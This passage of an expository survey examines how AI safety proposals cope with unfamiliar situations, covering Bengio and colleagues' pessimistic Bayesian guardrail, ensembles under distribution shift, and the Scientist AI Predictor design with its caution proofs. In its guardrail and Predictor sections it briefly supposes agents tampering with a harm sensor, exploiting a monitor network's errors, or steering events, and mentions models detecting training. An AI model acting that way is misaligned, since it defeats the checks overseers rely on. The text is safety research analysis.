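Liu and colleagues' solution is to estimate Z by averaging over several attempts at the same question, since every path implies the same Z at the optimum. In the traffic example, 6/0.6 and 1.5/0.15 both equal 10. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL, and the method also worked on a model with 235 billion parameters. These results make it much more plausible that this kind of training can scale. However, they measure success at mathematics and programming, and a model that finds several solutions won't necessarily recognise when all of them are wrong.

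### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how to put an upper limit on the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. They consider several theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. Following the majority could mean rejecting the correct theory. Always acting on the highest risk that any theory predicts can't underestimate the danger, but a single absurd theory could then block every action. The rule therefore has to take each theory's plausibility into account.

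Their first version assumes that all observations come independently from one distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. For the bridge, this product is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for the first theory and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the second, so the method uses the second theory's risk estimate of 0.6.

In the proof, p and h are the chosen theory's posterior and predicted harm, and p* and h* are the true theory's. The rule's choice of theory guarantees that p × h is at least p* × h*. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so p* is at least p. Therefore h is at least h*, so the rule doesn't underestimate the harm. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

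The second version drops the assumption of a single distribution, which makes it more relevant to unfamiliar cases. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. Suppose that

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any theory on the list predicts. A run of misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

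The drawback of this approach is its caution. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and we want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00000005. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 20 million could then be enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and the agent had to learn which features raised the payout. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent's aim conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk was above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns under each setting.

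With a very small α, the second rule blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better on safety and sometimes worse. The first rule was about as restrictive as the second with a small α. The pessimistic rules therefore had no clear practical advantage over averaging, even though the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates.

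Extra caution can still help with a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose a sensor records harm. One theory predicts whether an action causes harm, and another predicts whether it makes the sensor record harm. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, much like "safe" and "saferous". With a small enough α, both stay on the list. If tampering with the sensor is harm under the first theory, the rule can block an agent's first attempt to tamper.

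The researchers list several open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to find a pessimistic theory quickly enough while a system is running. A neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and the agent might learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

### Wrong priors and missing theories

The guarantees also require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Suppose the bridge is weak only when lorries cross at a certain speed, and no theory mentions speed. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on whichever theories come closest to the truth on the observed data. Those theories may all be wrong about the next lorry, and their agreement would look like certainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes how an overly narrow set of models can become "confidently wrong" in this way.

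*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a wrong set of models as somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence decreases as data accumulates. But that influence decreases only on questions the data helps answer. A million more crossings by light lorries would leave the odds between the two bridge theories at 9 to 1. In a new situation, the answer may depend mostly on the prior.

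*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging over many explanations can make predictions much worse in new situations. The paper describes an average over many settings of an image classifier's weights, sampled with a method that is accurate but takes a lot of computation. The average beat a single trained network by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary images, but on heavily pixelated images it scored 44% and the single network scored 69%.

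Images of handwritten digits illustrate part of the explanation. Their corner pixels are always black, which means a value of zero, so the weight attached to a corner pixel never affects the output in training. The data therefore provides no information about that weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it. If noise lights up the corner in a new image, the random weight disturbs the prediction. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes an unused weight to zero, so a single network trained this way ignores the corner.

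The researchers fixed part of the problem with a new prior that keeps such weights small. Bengio and his colleagues propose using one network to generate hypotheses about causes, instead of using a distribution over weights. That could avoid the trouble with corner pixels, but a learner would still need a prior over hypotheses, and that prior would matter most where the data is least informative.

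### The simpler alternative of an ensemble

Engineers can already keep several explanations with relatively little computation by using a deep ensemble. They train a handful of networks from different random starting points, average their predictions and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks did better than the Bayesian average, which takes much more computation, on most of the shifts they tested. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning, but adds that their advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated.

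An ensemble relies on the kind of disagreement that D'Amour and colleagues found among their 50 copies of an image classifier. But *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that this disagreement comes from random starting values. The members can all make the same mistake because there is no deliberate search for different explanations.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks that process linked data. The members of each ensemble learned very similar functions, and their predictions still agreed after the inputs changed, even though their errors grew. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested an ensemble of three networks that predict what happens next in a simulated environment. Disagreement between them rose by 13% when the environment's appearance changed and by 24% to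 28% when they received a substituted history, though these figures are rough because the ensemble had only three members.

If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, ten networks may all learn to detect grass and predict that an empty field contains cows. A sampler of explanations could in principle keep "the photograph shows the shape of a cow" and "the photograph shows grass" as separate hypotheses, and their conflicting predictions for the empty field would be a warning. This is possible only if the sampler's prior allows for both hypotheses and its training finds both.

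## How does Bengio's Scientist AI design treat unfamiliar questions?

Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a system that predicts but has no goals of its own, is supposed to give sensible probabilities even for statements about situations that no training record describes. Like any learner, it can only weigh explanations it can express, and it expresses them as statements in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" produces the output 0.05, the estimated probability that the statement is true.

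In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the right answer to such a query as a posterior. A query consists of a statement y and a context x, and the target is

p = P(y given x and the training data)

A neural network called the Predictor learns to output a number q that is close to p. One way to deal with new circumstances is to describe them in the context, x. For example, someone who asks about driving in London can include "traffic keeps to the left" in x. The Predictor can then take the rule into account without further training, if it has learned what such a sentence implies.

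### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model first learns to predict what people write, so its answer to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble what a person might write. Bengio wants to be able to ask about the world instead, so his design starts by labelling the training data, which he and his colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. The design labels direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It labels everything else as a communication act, a record that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time and place. For example, "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'" is either true or false, even though the opinion itself is neither.

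Recording who made a claim produces a true record even when the claim is false. One of the paper's examples is a statement by the Flat Earth Society in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record shows only that the society made the claim. Whether the Earth accelerates upwards is a latent variable, and the Predictor has to infer its probability from the rest of the data.

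In an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers would label whole databases, not individual sentences. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That seems plausible if the errors are scattered, but one mislabelled database could contain thousands of errors of the same kind. The boundary between factual statements and records of what someone said is also not entirely clear. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues would record a published scientific theory as something its authors said.

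### One disputed claim from start to finish

Suppose someone wants to know whether a herbal tablet lowers blood pressure, and 50 websites claim it does. The dataset records those claims as 50 communication acts. If a clinic has published blood-pressure readings from a trial, the dataset can record the readings as facts, but it records the clinic's conclusion about the tablet as another communication act.

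During training, a second component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. When the record is of someone making a claim, one of these statements must be the claim itself. For each web page, the Explainer therefore proposes "the tablet lowers blood pressure", and it might add "a company that sells the tablet paid for this page". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities so that they explain the records well and are consistent with each other.

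When the question arrives, the Predictor can answer in a single fast pass, which Bengio and colleagues compare to System 1. Say that this gives 0.80, perhaps because so many pages repeat the claim. The slower method, which they compare to System 2, averages over statements from the Explainer, much as the methods in the last section average over hypotheses. Suppose the Explainer proposes "one company paid for most of the pages". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.7. It also estimates that the tablet has a 0.1 chance of working if the statement is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. The averaged answer is

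q = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

A real question could involve so many such statements that the system couldn't add up every combination of true and false. It would instead draw truth values at random from the Predictor's probabilities and average the results.

The same question cannot have posteriors of both 0.80 and 0.25, and training penalises such inconsistencies. This is useful for unfamiliar questions because the network can improve its answers without being given the correct ones. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and the slow method gets every number from the same network. If the Predictor had put the chance that one company paid for the pages at 0.1, the average would have been 0.55. The method is most likely to help when the separate steps are more familiar than the whole question. In mathematics, for instance, a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence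 in a new conjecture than a quick guess can.

Software around the Predictor can also check how likely an answer is to cause harm before releasing it. Companies could use the same check as a guardrail on other AI systems' actions.

An answer can also create a new situation by changing what people do. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system publishes nothing, but publishing a probability q raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.5 × q, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the risk to 15%. A forecast of 20% would be correct, since the risk would then rise to 20%. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by training the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a given number. The surrounding software then searches for a number that would still be correct after its release, though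 there may be several or none.

The Predictor does not learn from the results of its own answers in the same training run. If it is asked whether a bank will fail, and the bank does fail, that fact can go into a larger dataset for training a later version. Bengio imposes this restriction so that training never rewards the Predictor for steering events. As a result, a Predictor with a blind spot keeps it until someone trains another version, unless users provide the missing information in the context.

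### What has to carry over from the training data

Bengio and colleagues base generalisation to future events partly on a requirement about mechanisms. In a causal model, a function f calculates each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. They require that

for every future variable y, there is a past variable y′ with f_y = f_y′

Rain in Montreal will depend on pressure and humidity in 2030 in the same way it did in 2020, so past weather is evidence about future weather. This is the strongest form of an idea that recurs in Bengio's work, that the underlying rules stay the same when surface conditions change.

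The requirement is reasonable for the laws of physics but harder to apply to markets, hospitals or customs, where the observable rules change. A deeper rule that stays fixed can always explain such a change, but then the learner has to find that rule.

Even a permanent rule may leave a new case undecided. Both theories of the bridge in the last section describe mechanisms that never change, so the requirement doesn't help us choose between them for a 40-tonne lorry. The same is true of a rule with a built-in condition, such as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise".

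The paper also assumes that the learner considers at least one correct causal model. This is much easier to accept than it would be for a short list of theories, because the models can be computer programs of any length. But a correct program could be very long, and the prior strongly favours short ones, so including it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that the Predictor will understand new sentences made of familiar words, as people do. It doesn't have to settle on one meaning for an ambiguous question, but it must not confidently rule out the meaning the user intended.

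The fact label makes generalising harder because the observed facts in training come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while nearly everything about psychology, politics and history is a communication act. A factual question about someone's intentions therefore pairs a label and a topic that are each familiar but rarely or never appear together in the observed data. Earlier sections described networks that failed this kind of test, such as one that inferred an object's shape from its colour because the two had gone together in training. A Predictor could similarly learn to treat the fact label as a sign that a question is about mathematics.

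The rule that the Explainer must always include the claim itself is meant to prevent this. It makes the Predictor use factual statements in every subject, even where nobody has observed whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts will also tend to be the best explanations, because one fact can account for many separate records. Suppose an eclipse has a 1% chance of happening at a certain time, and each of ten observatories has a 95% chance of reporting it if it happens. The probability of an eclipse with all ten reports is 0.01 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A model that treated the reports as unrelated events, each with a probability of 1%, would put the chance of all ten at one in a hundred billion billion.

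This shows why a learner should look for a common cause, but that cause need not be that the claim is true. Ten newspapers may repeat one press agency's mistake. To tell the difference, the Predictor needs other evidence, such as measurements, contradictions or the agency's history of errors. Where such evidence is scarce, the advantage of factual explanations is much less certain, and the paper presents this advantage as an assumption that researchers should test.

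### Confidence that the evidence doesn't support

Current language models often guess when they don't know a fact, as the tests described earlier show. The Scientist AI design aims to avoid a particular form of this error, in which the Predictor is almost certain although the posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues call the desired property epistemic caution. They define it at a level ρ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query if

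q > 1 − ρ/2 while p < 1 − ρ, or q < ρ/2 while p > ρ

At ρ = 0.1, it fails if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10.

| Predictor's answer q | Posterior p | Failure at level 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No, since the posterior is above 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.20 | No, since the answer is not above 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Yes |

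The third row shows that a cautious Predictor can still be very inaccurate. For example, one that answered 0.5 to every question would never fail. Caution is therefore of little use without accuracy, though a user who acts only on answers above 0.95 or below 0.05 would avoid the worst surprises.

The paper proves that the share of failures falls towards zero as training continues. The proof needs one more assumption, about convergence. After t steps of training, let δ_t be a small allowed error that shrinks to zero as t grows. The assumption is that

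the share of queries in use with |q − p| > δ_t also goes to zero

In every failure at level 0.1, q and p differ by more than 0.05. Once δ_t is below 0.05, every failure is therefore a query whose error exceeds δ_t, and the share of such queries tends to zero. If 0.2% of queries have errors that large, at most 0.2% can be failures. The same argument works for any level ρ, with ρ/2 in place of 0.05.

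### Does the proof assume what it sets out to show?

The proof that the Predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI design is cautious largely assumes that caution, at least for unfamiliar questions. Its convergence assumption is about the queries that people will put to the system after training. If the Predictor is close to the posterior on nearly all of those, it has already generalised, and caution follows in two lines. The proof is correct, but the assumption contains the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this when they later argue that the Predictor is accurate and describe caution as a premise of that argument.

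Bengio and his co-authors give a reason to expect convergence on unfamiliar questions. In ordinary training, a network can learn only from questions with known answers, and unseen cases have none. In the Scientist AI design, the prior and the data determine a posterior for every possible query, even if nobody knows the true answer. Engineers could therefore train the Predictor on unfamiliar questions too, by checking its answers for consistency. The paper treats generalisation as an optimisation problem, in which more computation can make up for missing labels.

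This differs from ordinary training, but no computer can train on every question. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose a context of ten statements from a list of 1,000. The network trains on a tiny fraction of the possible queries and must generalise to the rest, as any other network does. Bengio's 2022 study of modular networks also showed that training doesn't always find the best solution a network can represent.

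Comparing how common each kind of query is in training and in use gives a rough idea of how much coverage is enough to keep failures rare. If no kind of query is more than 100 times as common in use as in training, a failure rate of 0.01% on training queries could rise to at most 1% in use. There is no such limit if people ask a kind of question that training never included, for the same reason that reweighting can't help with unseen cases.

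The failure rate is also an average, so rare questions barely affect it. If one question in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the Predictor is overconfident on all of these and no others, the rate is only 0.1%. With enough further training, the rate would have to fall below 0.1%, so the Predictor would stop being overconfident on some of these questions, but nobody knows how much training that would take. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments test it under new conditions.

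That concession qualifies a stronger claim in Bengio's keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He argues there that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The paper supports this for most questions in the long run, but not for any particular answer to a rare question.

Even a perfect Predictor would only be as good as the posterior. If the prior gave the theory of the weak bridge a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the estimated risk for the 40-tonne lorry would be 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.6, or about 0.16%. A Predictor that output exactly this number would be cautious by the paper's definition, even if the bridge was weak and the true risk was 60%. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise such dangers.

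An estimate of the Predictor's error would help set a safe cutoff for risk. If the Predictor's estimate q is within 0.03 of the posterior and the highest acceptable risk is 0.05, a safe rule is to accept only estimates below 0.02. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would produce a confidence interval around each probability, and that he had a recipe for training this part. The paper leaves measuring the uncertainty from limited computation to future work. Such an estimator would also have to work on unfamiliar questions, where its errors would be hardest to detect.

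### Mistakes outside the safety result

The paper's main theorem is about safety. It concerns Predictors that would cause serious harm by underestimating danger in a coordinated way over many queries. Let R be the largest share of such Predictors among random networks with similar training losses, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. The theorem states that

probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

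To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could do severe harm to 100 people only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one random network in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

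Errors on unfamiliar questions are often far from independent. If the Predictor misunderstands a new slang word for despair, it may misjudge every conversation that contains the word, without aiming to cause harm. Three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure, possibly for a similar reason. The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous if such errors add up to the specified harm, but a common cause makes that pattern much more likely than the illustration suggests. Neither R nor C can currently be calculated in practice.

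The theorem explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as a single wrong answer about a 40-tonne lorry. Even if the safety argument is right that the Predictor has no hidden goals, the system could therefore still be unreliable in new situations.

### Would the fact label work for questions about people?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, questioned how well the design would handle subjects with few verified facts. He could imagine a model trained on facts from the hard sciences either doing well in psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that if the model failed, it would probably do so by lacking confidence, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. He would welcome that, because a system that lacks the knowledge to answer a serious safety question should not give a confident answer.

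That would be a good way to fail, but it follows from the convergence assumption and no one has observed it. The neural networks described in earlier sections were often confidently wrong in new conditions. Too little confidence would also be a problem, because if the system withheld an answer to most questions about people and politics, it would be little help in the areas Wiblin said interest people most.

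Wiblin also questioned whether the labels were necessary, since current language models rarely say that the Earth is flat even though some of their training text does. Bengio accepted this for well-known conspiracy theories, but said that models still pick up biases that most people share. He agreed that today's models probably represent the truth internally, but said that users have no reliable way to ask for it because the models learned to answer as a person would. He said the verified facts mainly serve to teach the Predictor a form of question that asks about the world. The design would not work without any such facts, he said, although whether a particular theorem was true would matter little when someone later asked about psychology.

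The labels cannot reveal everything the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues note that the network could hold information in its internal numbers that never appears in its answers. It might then give a moderate probability because its answer leaves out some of that information, rather than because evidence is lacking.

Bengio predicted that the system would outperform current models trained with the same resources, partly because models that use causal structure generalise better to new distributions. The evidence that they do is mixed, as earlier sections showed. Wiblin asked why AI companies weren't investing in the idea if it could improve performance. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

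### What LawZero has built and tested

The July paper sets out what the labelling step must achieve, but it doesn't include a complete algorithm for that step, a working Predictor or any experiments. Its formal argument applies only to a system trained from scratch on labelled data. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be much cheaper, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee would no longer hold.

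Bengio said LawZero planned to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception falls as the fine-tuning continues. In LawZero's earlier experiments, a little fine-tuning on any data lowered the benchmark scores of most of the freely available models it tried. Bengio suspects that developers had fitted these models too closely to the benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces real ability.

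These comparisons would measure honesty and general capability more than performance on unfamiliar questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct test as one of the checks on their assumptions about language. Researchers would ask factual questions on subjects that had appeared in training mostly as communication acts. They could also reword or translate a question, or change only its label, and see whether the probabilities changed as they should. If the Predictor consistently gave nearly the same probability to "the tablet lowers blood pressure" and "a website said that the tablet lowers blood pressure", the labels would be failing to distinguish a claim from a report that someone made it.

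LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, which doesn't address how a Scientist AI would handle unfamiliar questions. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training. The page omits the July paper, so it may omit other work too.

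In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers in Montreal were building. Canada and Germany will give LawZero up to 300 million dollars to speed up the work, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*. Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.
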